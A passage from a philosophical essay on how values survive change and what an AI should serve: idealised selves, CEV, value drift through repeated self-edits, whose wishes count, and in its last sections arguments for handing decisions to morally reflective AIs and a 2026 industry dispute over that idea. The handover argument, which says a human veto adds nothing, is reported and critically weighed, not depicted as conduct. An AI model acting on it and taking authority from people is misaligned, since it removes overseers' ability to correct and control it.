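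He gives very distant selves more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it might not justify encouraging everyone to fill their lives with cheesecake. An order to do something specific therefore needs much more agreement and predictability than a warning that we will regret something.

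The reason is that a veto usually leaves more options. If there are a thousand possible futures, a mistaken veto of one leaves 999, while a mistaken order to bring about one rules out the other 999. This advantage shrinks as the number of options falls, and with only two, forbidding one is the same as commanding the other. Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the rules might make it too hard to correct the designers' first attempt, and he stopped treating them as a necessary part of the starting procedure.

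He also compares regret after self-modification to regret after learning a fact. He suspects that if people routinely edited themselves, Fred's horror after losing his hatred would seem much like his disappointment after opening the wrong box. Fred could predict both reactions and would want a helper to take them into account.

But the diamond is in box B whatever Fred feels, whereas removing his hatred changes the person who is judging. The comparison still works for Fred because he already believed that hatred was no reason to kill. It doesn't work for the father in the small-steps case. After two hundred edits he may regret every hour he spent worrying about his children, but he never wished to become someone who would.

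Ruth's case is harder because she did wish to be free of her grief. If the extrapolation first gives her the character she wishes for, it may weaken her grief and then rely on whatever the calmer Ruth thinks of the ward. If she first learns that her love for her brother depends partly on being able to grieve, she may withdraw the wish. The result can therefore depend on the order of the clauses. Telling her the facts first seems better, because her wish was partly based on a mistake about what she would lose.

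Yudkowsky doesn't think our present reactions should settle everything either. He imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would have been glad to see the end of slavery, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects any good future to include something that would horrify us too. An extrapolation that never went beyond what we would readily accept would preserve our mistakes along with our values.

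### Who chooses the idealisation

Many processes could count as idealising someone, and *On the limits of idealized values* is about how to choose among them. Carlsmith's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person's present attitudes conflict, so she has no finished set of values for an idealised self to look up.
2. Her values must therefore be whatever the right idealisation would produce.
3. Different idealisations would produce different values.
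4. What makes one of them right must be a standard independent of her attitudes, her actual attitudes, or her idealised attitudes.
5. Each of these leaves important choices open or raises the same question again.

The first step is what separates people from Clippy, whose programmers could simply read its goal. The fifth needs the most defence.

The most promising independent standard is full information, because someone who knows everything can't be missing a relevant fact. This works well for Carlsmith's example of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. It doesn't help much with Giovanni, who holds three inconsistent beliefs: that it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between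 the two. Giovanni has to give up one of these beliefs, but he could know everything about suits, charities and drowning and still not know which.

Full information may not be possible for one person. David Sobel points out that part of the experience of living in a sheltered religious community, such as the Amish, is knowing little about other ways of life. Someone who has already experienced many other lives can't experience that one as its members do. She could try each life in turn, forgetting the others each time, and recover all her memories at the end. But she would no longer be sheltered when she compared them, and her memories may not convey how the life felt when she was. Sobel also suggests that a fully informed self might regard our lives as we would regard life after severe brain damage, and might think we would be better off dead.

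Connie Rosati doubts that a fully informed self can speak for us, because its judgement depends on its personality. Appreciating a life from the inside takes certain traits, and the traits needed for one life can prevent someone from appreciating another. For example, a person who can feel the appeal of solitude may be unable to feel the appeal of constant company. Whoever makes the final comparison between lives must have some traits rather than others, and those traits will affect the verdict. Rosati asks why the original person should accept the judgement of someone whose character may be so unlike her own.

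We could let the woman's actual attitudes determine how to idealise her, so that if she trusts calm more than anger, her idealised self should be calm. This approach has three problems. First, she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about everything else. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting system and decides to vote on it using the best one. Second, the approach gives her views about reflection power over all her other attitudes. In Carlsmith's example, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and also wishes she didn't want that. Most people would side with the wish, but, as Watson objected to Frankfurt, it is still only another desire. Third, if her present views about reflection determine everything, they can't be mistaken, so the ideal self of someone who preferred to stop thinking at twenty would be a permanently ignorant twenty-year-old.

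One response to that outcome is that she would choose a better method if she were more idealised, but then we need to know which idealised self should choose. Asking the self that the method produces doesn't help, because nearly any process can produce somebody who approves of it. Adding more checks doesn't settle the question either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten checking every step for just as long, but he can always ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies or a further level of checking.

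Yudkowsky foresaw part of this difficulty. It is circular for a person to define wisdom as what she would call wise if she were wiser, so she can instead ask what she would call wise if she knew more and thought faster, and then let that slightly wiser self choose the next definition. This avoids the circularity by starting with improvements that need less judgement. Part of the problem remains, because the method doesn't determine which facts she should learn first or how she should resolve a conflict like Giovanni's.

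### Galaxy Joe

A fully informed self would need far more memory than any human brain could hold, so Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, whom he calls galaxy Joe. His ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that no human concept describes. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no.

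Carlsmith imagines choosing between creating a world favoured by galaxy Joe, his idealised self, and creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He leans towards the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that made galaxy Joe. But he can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that he can't see, or has simply become an alien who began as a human being. He doubts that this question always has an answer.

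Galaxy Joe is an advanced version of Carlsmith whom Carlsmith can't understand, but who is supposed to judge what Carlsmith values. The distinction between commanding and forbidding doesn't help here, because if the only options are the world with the puppies and the world with the mirrors, a warning against the puppies is also an order to build the mirrors.

It is also odd to treat such a being as the true voice of the creature it started from. If scientists enhanced a dog until it had a brain the size of a galaxy, few people would ask it whether to euthanise the original dog. The idea is even stranger for an ant or a rock. Humans may be different because they can already think about their values and want to improve them. It is hard to say how far that wish extends, and it may not include having a brain the size of a galaxy.

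The order in which someone learns things adds to the problem. A man might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and befriend libertarians. If he had met somebody else first, the same books might not have interested him. Carlsmith suspects that something similar could happen to idealised selves. Suppose one idealised Ruth spends her first thousand years with the dying and her second studying geometry, and another does the reverse. They end up with all the same information, but the first may see geometry as a rest from more important work, while the second may see time with the dying as an interruption to her studies. Neither has made a factual mistake, and the facts don't require either order.

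Carlsmith trusts one kind of idealised self. He imagines a ghost of himself that can go anywhere in space and time, has endless patience, and can replay events to see what would have happened otherwise. He trusts it more because it isn't much smarter than he is and can't alter its own mind. His trust begins to fade when he imagines letting it copy itself, try out new minds and build civilisations. An adviser like the first ghost could help Ruth see what an edit would do to her brother, but it couldn't understand the advanced self any better than she could.

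### Whether people's idealised values would agree

CEV has a further difficulty, because it needs many people's idealised selves to agree. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect some agreement. Many disputes come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and others from impulses that people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because two groups that each want the other to suffer have opposing wishes, while the wishes of people who love everybody add up.

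In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith explains why this may not be enough. Two sets of values can agree about every familiar choice but disagree completely about the best possible world. Most moral views favour giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor, but if taken to extremes, one view might fill the universe with blissful rats and another with people singing hymns. Scott Alexander compares them to train lines that share the same track for several stops and then end on opposite sides of the map. Somebody with enough power to build exactly the world she wanted would take her values to their extreme.

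Yudkowsky has argued that losing even one part of human value could make the future worthless. His examples include a future in which people never get bored and repeat a single perfect experience for ever, and one in which everyone lives in a simulated world of pleasures. But Carlsmith has friends who think such futures would be fine. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be almost as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as Clippy, an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips. Even two people who wanted only to maximise pleasure might disagree about exactly which kind. Taken far enough, this reasoning would lead each person to trust only her present self, since she might be slightly different tomorrow.

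Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. His point is that general arguments for distrusting AI values also apply to human values unless humans converge, and nobody has shown that they would. He also notes that much of the danger depends on assuming that one agent has complete power. People have never all had the same values, and they live together partly by preventing anyone from gaining that much power.

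Readers of Carlsmith's essay on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much this matters for ordinary life. One argued that if people with different values were such a threat, everyone should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of eight billion, which seems wrong. Another replied that ordinary people's concerns overlap a great deal, since hardly anybody wants to remove the oxygen from the air and most people care about one another for their own sake. The second reader is right that Carlsmith's worry is about extremes. But radical self-modification could make extreme choices ordinary, because people could edit themselves to enjoy almost anything.

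Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the researcher Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, is the fullest recent case against expecting agreement. They think present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, those who want pleasure and those who want their preferences satisfied may want very different lives. People also conform for practical reasons. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

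Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may move much further apart as they reflect more. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in directions five degrees apart will be less than a metre apart after ten metres, but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. Self-modification would widen the gap, because some people would stay much as they are while others enhanced themselves or became uploads and edited themselves into a huge variety of minds.

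Some philosophers still expect agreement. Smith thinks that when we talk about reasons, we assume that fully rational people would all want the same things for a given situation. If there is a moral truth independent of what anybody wants, reflection might lead people to it. But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this truth might seem strange or unwelcome, and that people could avoid learning it or believe it without being motivated by it. If there is no such truth, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little that would lead people to agree. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is the best to produce.

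They therefore doubt a popular middle position, that humans would agree with one another on reflection but not with aliens or AIs. Shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to the same values, and anything that could, such as a compelling argument, might persuade aliens too. If this is right, the stranger with our values may be less remarkable than it seems. Either reflection leads most thoughtful beings to the same values, so strangers will often share ours, or it doesn't, and Ruth and her brother may end up with very different ones.

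But Moorhouse and MacAskill set a demanding standard by asking whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could contain. Our values could survive in a future that falls well short of that. If Ruth's idealised self wanted a world of hospices and her brother's wanted a world of music, a world with some of each would disappoint both, but neither would think they had lost everything they cared about.

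### Learning where values came from

An idealised self would know how it came to have its values, and some philosophers think this knowledge would undermine many of them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain why with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man who believes baobab trees are native to Australia discovers that somebody gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but he no longer has any justification for it.

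Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on our values because natural selection shaped them. Selection favoured whatever values helped our ancestors reproduce. According to Sharon Street, there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped them, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched those truths. Others apply the argument more narrowly. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use it against egoism but think that concern for everyone's good survives it, while François Jaquet uses it against favouring our own species. Hanson was tempted to draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, that succeeding under selection is what we value most deeply.

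Dale and Saad think that evolution could still cast doubt on our values even if those values depend on our attitudes. Street takes values to depend on attitudes, which seems to leave no separate truth for evolution to have missed. But her theory is itself a claim about how things are, and evolution might have misled us about that too. An idealised self who learned the facts about evolution could also give up a value. In Dale and Saad's example, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief after reflecting with full information about its origins. If her idealised attitudes determine what is right, evidence about those origins is evidence against her belief.

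Suppose an idealised Ruth learns that caring for siblings spread because siblings share genes. She might be unmoved, because she loves her brother and has never cared about his genes. Or she might decide that she has no good reason to favour him over a stranger. Both reactions are consistent with the facts. Dale and Saad raise a similar worry about AI systems. A system that learned to reject favouritism towards one species might also reject people's belief that their friends and families matter, a belief Dale and Saad think may well be justified. Debunking arguments are therefore another point at which two careful idealisations could diverge, with one keeping an attachment that the other loses.

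Yudkowsky's clause about which desires to count gives Ruth some protection. If she would not want a fact about genes to decide whom she loves, the extrapolation should respect that. But a racist might also want his contempt to survive learning where it came from. Protecting every attitude that someone wants to protect would leave little room for moral correction.

### Acting on partial agreement

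Full agreement may not be necessary. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of CEV, Yudkowsky uses the example of people who all want an AI not to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. CEV should protect them from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If people didn't coherently want even this protection under some definition of CEV, that definition would probably be faulty. In his original essay, Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing in the relevant sense. The procedure should then stop safely instead of inventing an answer, though its designers could try another reasonable definition.

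Agreement doesn't guarantee a decent result. Yudkowsky admits that 80 per cent of people might remain selfish even after extrapolation. They could agree to let anyone create innocent beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. He refuses to write a list of rights into the starting procedure, because whoever wrote it would be imposing their own views and would get some of the rights wrong. He instead considers a Last Judge, a person who could look at the outcome and allow or stop it, but not change it. The Last Judge would protect people from some disasters, but the decision would depend on an ordinary human's reaction to a future that may horrify ordinary humans even if it is good.

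People who disagree can also bargain. Forethought gives the example of a large group that wants a good society of a familiar kind and a smaller group that wants as much happiness as possible. The first could have the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) discusses a similar division between people who want the future to remain recognisably human in its values and people who think a great future must have radically different ones. A compromise might suit both. Bargaining works less well between groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose.

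Threats can make bargaining dangerous. In a 2023 addition to his later account, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one proposal, under which a random person becomes dictator if people fail to agree. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and each of the others values heaven at 1 and hell at −100. For them, the random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing, worth 0. They would therefore have reason to give the cruel minority every resource in exchange for not creating hell. So the result of a bargain can depend as much on what happens if people fail to agree as on anybody's idealised values.

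Carlsmith partly tolerates disagreement among his possible idealised selves. Words like "bald" are useful even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald man may have. Similarly, his idealised selves may disagree about what is best while nearly all of them reject torturing cats or devoting the universe to eating bricks. He can then say that these would be mistakes for him without knowing which idealised self is the true one.

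This gives the criterion firm answers in several of the test cases. The faithful upload keeps the woman's values, since any extrapolation from the upload would match one from her. Nearly any reasonable idealisation of the original father would object to becoming a man who doesn't care whether his children are hungry. The journalist's idealised selves would also reject her conversion if the extrapolation starts from who she was before the drug. If it starts from the convert, it may only produce a wiser, better-informed loyalist. The stranger passes if it wants what our idealised selves would want, though the match would be coincidence rather than survival. The criterion gives no firm answer about the incomprehensible advanced self, because the authority of the idealised selves who could understand it is most in doubt.

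Carlsmith doesn't think he has to obey his idealised selves, even where they agree. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and everything in himself that led to it. Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers, and to accept that some of his values will depend on choices he has yet to make.

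Ruth could use such advisers before her first edit. If nearly all of them warned that weakening her grief would also take away much of her love for her brother, she would have an excellent reason not to go ahead, even if they disagreed about everything else. If she waited to ask, each edit would make them less useful, because it would change the woman they were extrapolated from.

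## What an AI should serve under each criterion

Unlike Ruth, who can decide when to consult her idealised advisers, the makers of a powerful AI have to decide in advance whose judgement it will follow. The criteria of survival give different answers.

### The verdicts side by side

In the table, "yes" means our values survive in the successor. Endorsement has three rows because the verdict depends on when the person approves.

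| Criterion | Faithful upload | Small-steps father | Contented convert | Advanced self | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sameness | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Descent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Psychological continuity | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Approval beforehand | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| Approval afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
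| Approval from the start | Yes | No | No | Unknown | No |
| Idealised extrapolation | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The stranger fails all three endorsement tests because nobody went through a change that they could approve. The reasons for the unsettled entries are these:

- Continuity, faithful upload and contented convert: both pass on the wide rule, which allows any reliable cause, but the upload and the drugged convert fail on the narrow rule, which requires the normal one.
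- Continuity, advanced self: it passes if a single mind grew through overlapping stages, but not if many generations separate it from the people who began.
- Approval beforehand, advanced self: people at each stage agreed to the next enhancement, but they may not have understood what it would do.
- Exact sameness and approval from the start, advanced self: no present human understands its aims well enough to check.
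- Extrapolation, contented convert: the answer depends on whether we start from the journalist or from the convert.
- Extrapolation, advanced self: the only advisers who could understand it may not speak for us.
- Extrapolation, stranger: it may share our present values and still not want what we would want on reflection.

One criterion implies another only if every successor that passes the first also passes the second, so a single counterexample shows that it doesn't. The father descends from us, is continuous with his first self and approves of every edit, yet he fails exact sameness, approval from the start and extrapolation. The stranger can pass exact sameness or extrapolation without any descent, continuity or approval. Neither of those two implies the other, because a stranger that shares our present values, mistakes included, may never correct them as we would, and one that already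 holds the values we would reach on reflection doesn't share our present ones.

Under the wide rule, the convert is continuous with the journalist even though the journalist didn't approve of the change beforehand. If an advanced self emerged over many generations, there could be descent and approval without continuity, because each generation could approve of the next without passing on any memories. Approval from the start doesn't require values to stay exactly the same, since the younger Ruth would probably have approved of her later view of honesty. Such approval can also rest on a mistake that an idealised self would correct.

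The one exception is that anyone who passes the continuity or endorsement tests also descends from us in the barest sense, because a changed person always comes from the person she was before. But Clippy also descends from us in that sense. The exception disappears if our values have to help produce the successor's values. The convert's loyalty came from the officials' drug, not from anything the journalist cared about, and a person can approve beforehand of a change that would have happened anyway.

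### Forty edits

Suppose a million people have become uploads, and an AI runs their computers and carries out any edits to their minds. Caring about other people's suffering makes the uploads sad, so they ask the AI to reduce this concern by 5 per cent. They know what the edit will do, approve of it after a week's thought and still approve of it afterwards. Then they ask for another, and keep asking. Each edit removes 5 per cent of the remaining concern, so about 36 per cent is left after twenty edits and about 13 per cent after forty. An upload who would once have given up a hundred hours to spare a stranger some terrible pain would give up about thirteen hours after the fortieth edit.

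What the AI does depends on its alignment target. Assume that the first uploads, if asked before any edits, would have accepted losing at most a tenth of their concern in return for an easier life. To compare the targets at edits 20 and 40, assume also that the earlier edits went ahead, whether or not this AI would have helped with them.

| What the AI serves | Edit 1 | Edit 20 | Edit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
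| Fixed present values | Refuses | Refuses and wants to undo the first 19 | Refuses and wants to undo the first 39 |
| The lineage | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Whoever is continuous with us | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| What people approve beforehand | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| What people approve afterwards | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| What people approve from the start | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
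| Extrapolated wishes of the people at the start | Probably looks for a better edit | Refuses | Refuses |

An AI that serves the lineage helps as long as the uploads and their copies do well. If caring less about strangers made them spread faster, it might suggest the edits itself. An AI that serves whoever is continuous with us has no reason to object either, because each edit weakens one trait and leaves all memories and plans alone. Comparing the last uploads directly with the first wouldn't change its answer, because unlike the father, who lost every trait he started with, these uploads have kept nearly everything except their compassion.

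Approval beforehand and approval afterwards lead to the same actions here only because the uploads ask for each edit. An AI that serves approval afterwards could carry out all forty edits overnight without waiting for them to ask, if it predicts that they will be grateful.

Approval from the start permits two edits, which leave just over 90 per cent of the original concern, and rules out the third, which would leave about 86 per cent. The uploads' extrapolated wishes are harder to predict at edit 1. Some uploads may be too distressed to help anyone, and their idealised selves might welcome a small reduction. Others would learn, as Ruth should have, that the sadness and the concern depend on each other. An edit that eased the distress without reducing the concern would probably suit both groups. By edit 20, nearly any idealised version of the first uploads would object.

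The choice of target also affects what the AI does between edits. Suppose it initially uses 100 units of computing power to relieve suffering outside the uploads' world, and adjusts this amount to match how much the people it serves care about that suffering. If it serves the uploads as they are now, it uses 36 units after twenty edits and 13 after forty. If it serves the first uploads, it still uses 100. The current uploads could complain that serving the first uploads wastes their resources on something they hardly care about any more. The people outside could reply that they never agreed to the edits, and that serving the current uploads cuts their help by 87 per cent after forty edits.

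### The people alive at the start or at each later time

An AI could also redo the extrapolation each time it makes a decision, starting from whoever is alive then. At edit 40 it would start from uploads with less than 14 per cent of their original concern. Better knowledge and reasoning might restore some of the lost concern, but they might only produce well-informed people who care little about strangers. So two AIs that both use idealised extrapolation could disagree about edit 40 just because they extrapolate from people at different dates.

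In Arbital's account of CEV, Yudkowsky would have the AI serve the idealised wishes of the people now alive, because this group includes everyone in the present political process and has a simple boundary. The dead have a say only if the idealised living want to give them one. Infants and members of tribes that have never heard of AI count too, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. A child born a week after the AI starts will also live in that future, but under this rule the child's wishes matter only as much as the idealised selves of people already alive at the start want them to.

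Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes a version of CEV in which the AI serves everyone who exists when it acts. After each action, it adds any new beings to that group and extrapolates again. Moret warns against a similar rule, under which the AI serves everyone who *would* exist after its action. Suppose eight billion people are alive and the AI can make eighty billion simple minds whose only wish is to see the colour blue. Under that rule, it could create them, show them blue and satisfy ten-elevenths of everyone, even if it ignored the people completely.

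Under Moret's rule, only the beings who already exist can decide whether to create those minds. Their idealised selves would presumably refuse, knowing that the newcomers will have a say. This stops the AI from choosing masters who are easy to please. It protects less against the forty edits. The idealised first uploads might foresee where the edits lead and stop them early, but if a few edits went ahead by mistake, the AI would then extrapolate from people who already cared less. Each later group would have less reason to object than the one before.

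### What the ancient Greeks should have asked for

Serving only the people alive at the start avoids this kind of drift, but it risks lock-in. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks ask a superintelligence for glorious deaths in battle, and later generations are stuck with that goal. One might conclude that any fixed instruction would be just as foolish, so the AI has to be free to change and grow.

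Yudkowsky answers by asking what the Greeks should have done instead. An AI whose goals changed at random would eventually stop pursuing glorious deaths, but it might replace them with something worse. Telling it to do what is right wouldn't help unless the Greeks could turn "right" into a question it could compute. If they told it to act on whatever people will think in a thousand years, its own actions would influence what people came to think. And if it did nothing, everyone might by then have accidentally edited themselves into permanent bliss.

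He thinks they should specify which kinds of change count as improvements, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. A Greek who wanted to die in battle because he believed the gods would reward him could then lose that wish if he learned they wouldn't. The forty edits wouldn't qualify, because the uploads learn nothing from them.

This approach is much better than a list of Greek virtues, but it still locks in some choices. The Greeks would have had to choose whose minds to extrapolate, and they might well have left out their slaves. They would also have had to decide whether to inspect the result. If they did, they might have been horrified by a future without glorious deaths and cancelled it. If they didn't, a design mistake could have turned the world into paperclips. Yudkowsky's Last Judge, who can only allow or stop the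 outcome, would limit the temptation to interfere, but a Greek judge might have stopped a future like our present.

Targets that follow people's current wishes can also allow lock-in. After the fortieth edit, the uploads could tell the AI to hold their concern at 13 per cent permanently. An AI that served whatever they endorsed would comply, and nobody could then revise a value that had only recently drifted to that level.

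### Whose values count

Moret argues that extrapolating only human wishes repeats the mistake of leaving out slaves. Designers can't leave the AI to work out whose wishes to include, because it has to start from somebody's. Moret would include all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences, including animals and any digital minds that people create. A being would qualify if it had more than a negligible chance of being sentient.

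The argument compares leaving out animals and digital minds to a laboratory extrapolating only its chief executive's wishes, or only men's. The laboratory's defenders could say that these people would care about everyone else after enough reflection. They might, but hardly anyone left out would accept the risk. Arbital defends excluding animals in much the same way, saying that if we ought to care about mammals, our idealised selves will find that out. Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals, since people already kill them in enormous numbers for the taste of meat. Digital minds would be easy to copy, so neglecting them could cause suffering on a vast scale.

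Yudkowsky has two further replies. First, idealised animals might have wishes that horrify us, and could even outvote humans and choose to rule over other suffering animals. Second, including everyone alive is partly meant to avoid a fight over who controls the AI, and animals can't join that fight. The second reply explains why a project might leave animals out, but not why they matter less. A reader of Arbital also doubted that the aim of avoiding a fight singles out the people now alive as the group to include. Someone rich might propose weighting people by their influence, someone with many children might want to count future generations, and giving everyone an equal share would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

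The worry about strange wishes is a better objection, because an enhanced squirrel, like the enhanced chimpanzee, might be a new animal with new values. But an AI could consider how a squirrel's life feels without asking what the squirrel would want if it were a philosopher, and that would address much of Moret's concern.

Including the people outside the uploads' world would help them in a similar way. The AI would keep relieving their suffering for their own sake, however little the uploads cared. But including them would not preserve the uploads' compassion, so an AI can protect everyone a value used to benefit while the value disappears.

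### Combining targets

Serving present approval permits all forty edits, while serving fixed values also blocks changes like Ruth's new view of honesty. One mixed target might avoid both problems by letting people make any change they approved of beforehand, unless the idealised selves of the people at the start would forbid it. Later people would choose the direction and the idealised selves could only rule some directions out, which fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that very distant selves should have more power to forbid than to command.

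The veto has to apply to the whole series of changes. Suppose the idealised first uploads would forbid anything that took their concern below 80 per cent of its original level. The fourth edit leaves about 81 per cent and the fifth would leave about 77, so the AI would stop after four. If it checked only whether each further loss of 5 per cent was tolerable, it could allow all forty edits.

A permanent veto is still a limited form of lock-in, since people living ten thousand years later might have good reasons to reject it. Designers could reduce this danger by letting the veto apply only when nearly all reasonable idealisations of the first people agree. They would also have to decide what the AI should do when those idealised selves can't understand a change. If the AI forbids such changes, nobody can become a being too advanced for those selves to understand, however good that being's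 life might be. If it permits them, the veto gives no protection against the changes we are least able to judge for ourselves.

Arbital describes a different mixture, for a project that extrapolates everyone but fears the result. Perhaps 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would be happy to own artificial people as slaves. The procedure has four steps:

1. Extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive.
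2. Extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, and let them accept or reject the first result without changing it.
3. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out any part that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. Let the contributors vote again, and shut the AI down safely if they still refuse.

The contributors must judge only whether a result is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get something they liked better. This limits their power, but still lets a small group make the final decision about everyone's future. The defence of this arrangement is that people who would have ignored everyone else can't fairly complain when others leave out the part of them that would have done so.

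Anthropic has published a document that sets a mixed target for its AI model Claude, which people already use. The passage appears in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026). If there is a true ethics that binds every rational agent, Anthropic hopes Claude will be good by that standard. If there isn't, Claude should follow any consensus that would emerge from the endorsed growth and extrapolation of humanity's moral traditions. If there is no such consensus, Claude should follow the document's own ideals, including honesty and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

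This order lets developers train a model without first settling the nature of ethics. But "endorsed" could refer to any of the three kinds of approval, which give different results for the forty edits. And if a true ethics exists, an AI that follows it might have no reason to keep any human value that conflicts with it.

### The case for morally reflective AIs

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay in June 2026 as a visiting scholar at Forethought, would go further and hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The handover would require strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims, were excellent at moral philosophy, had stable preferences and wouldn't lock in their current values. They would also need to be far more intelligent than people and to have proved themselves on less important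 decisions, such as running a company. Current models don't meet these conditions.

The essay gives three main reasons to expect AIs to decide better than people. An AI's makers can choose its character, whereas evolution shaped ours without regard to morality. AIs could also be much more intelligent than people, and they could decide quickly enough to keep up with very fast technological change. Bentham's Bulldog adds that every past society made terrible moral mistakes, so ours is probably making some too.

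The essay compares three futures. In the best, the world follows the correct values. In the second, it follows a compromise among reasonable moral views. In the third, it continues much as it does today. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that each is worth less than a tenth as much as the one before, which would make the third worth less than 1 per cent of the best. If reflection left half of humanity wanting to maximize total welfare, the compromise would give that view half the seats in an imaginary parliament of moral theories. The argument depends heavily on the guessed ratios between the futures' values.

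A natural alternative is for AIs to advise and people to decide. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore moral advice they dislike, for instance about the suffering of wild animals, and argues that a human veto would no more improve an AI's decisions than a beginner's veto would improve Magnus Carlsen's chess. But Carlsen and the beginner agree about what counts as winning, while people and AIs may not agree about what makes a future good. If there is no moral truth independent of what people care about, the person with the veto is partly deciding what counts as a good future.

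Bentham's Bulldog argues that the AIs should follow moral truths if they exist, and otherwise pursue an improved compromise among human values. People would ask the AIs whether moral truths exist once they had good evidence of the AIs' philosophical ability, which they could gather by surveying philosophers and devising tests. This might work while people can still follow the AIs' reasoning. After that, they couldn't check the AIs' answer, just as they can't check the explanation given by the incomprehensible advanced self.

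The essay also argues that fear of an alien future is no reason to keep people in charge. Keeping values much the same over very long periods would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. If values do change, they will end up alien to us whether or not AIs make the decisions. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands exact sameness, but it is weaker against someone who thinks the kind of change matters, since persuading Aristotle that slavery is wrong is very different from dulling his concern for others forty times. Bentham's Bulldog would accept that difference, and fears that without reflective AIs the values that spread best will become dominant, so the remaining disagreement is about whether people or AIs should do the reflecting.

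One objection to a handover is that it would deprive people of their vote. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand decisions to representatives. Digital minds might one day vastly outnumber humans, so the only way to keep humans in charge might be to deny those minds political rights. Humans could still control the solar system while AIs decided what to do with distant galaxies. Voters can remove their representatives, though, and Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this point and wants an early handover to include a legal way for humans to take power back.

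Reflective AIs would probably refuse most of the forty edits if they thought compassion was important. They might equally conclude that the uploads had cared too little about suffering to begin with. Such a handover would preserve human values only as a side effect, and only where the AIs judged those values right or gave them a place in the compromise.

### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand over control in this way. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, they reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing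 to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They argue similarly that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

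Other companies' leaders spoke against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with" one. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). On 30 November, he and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

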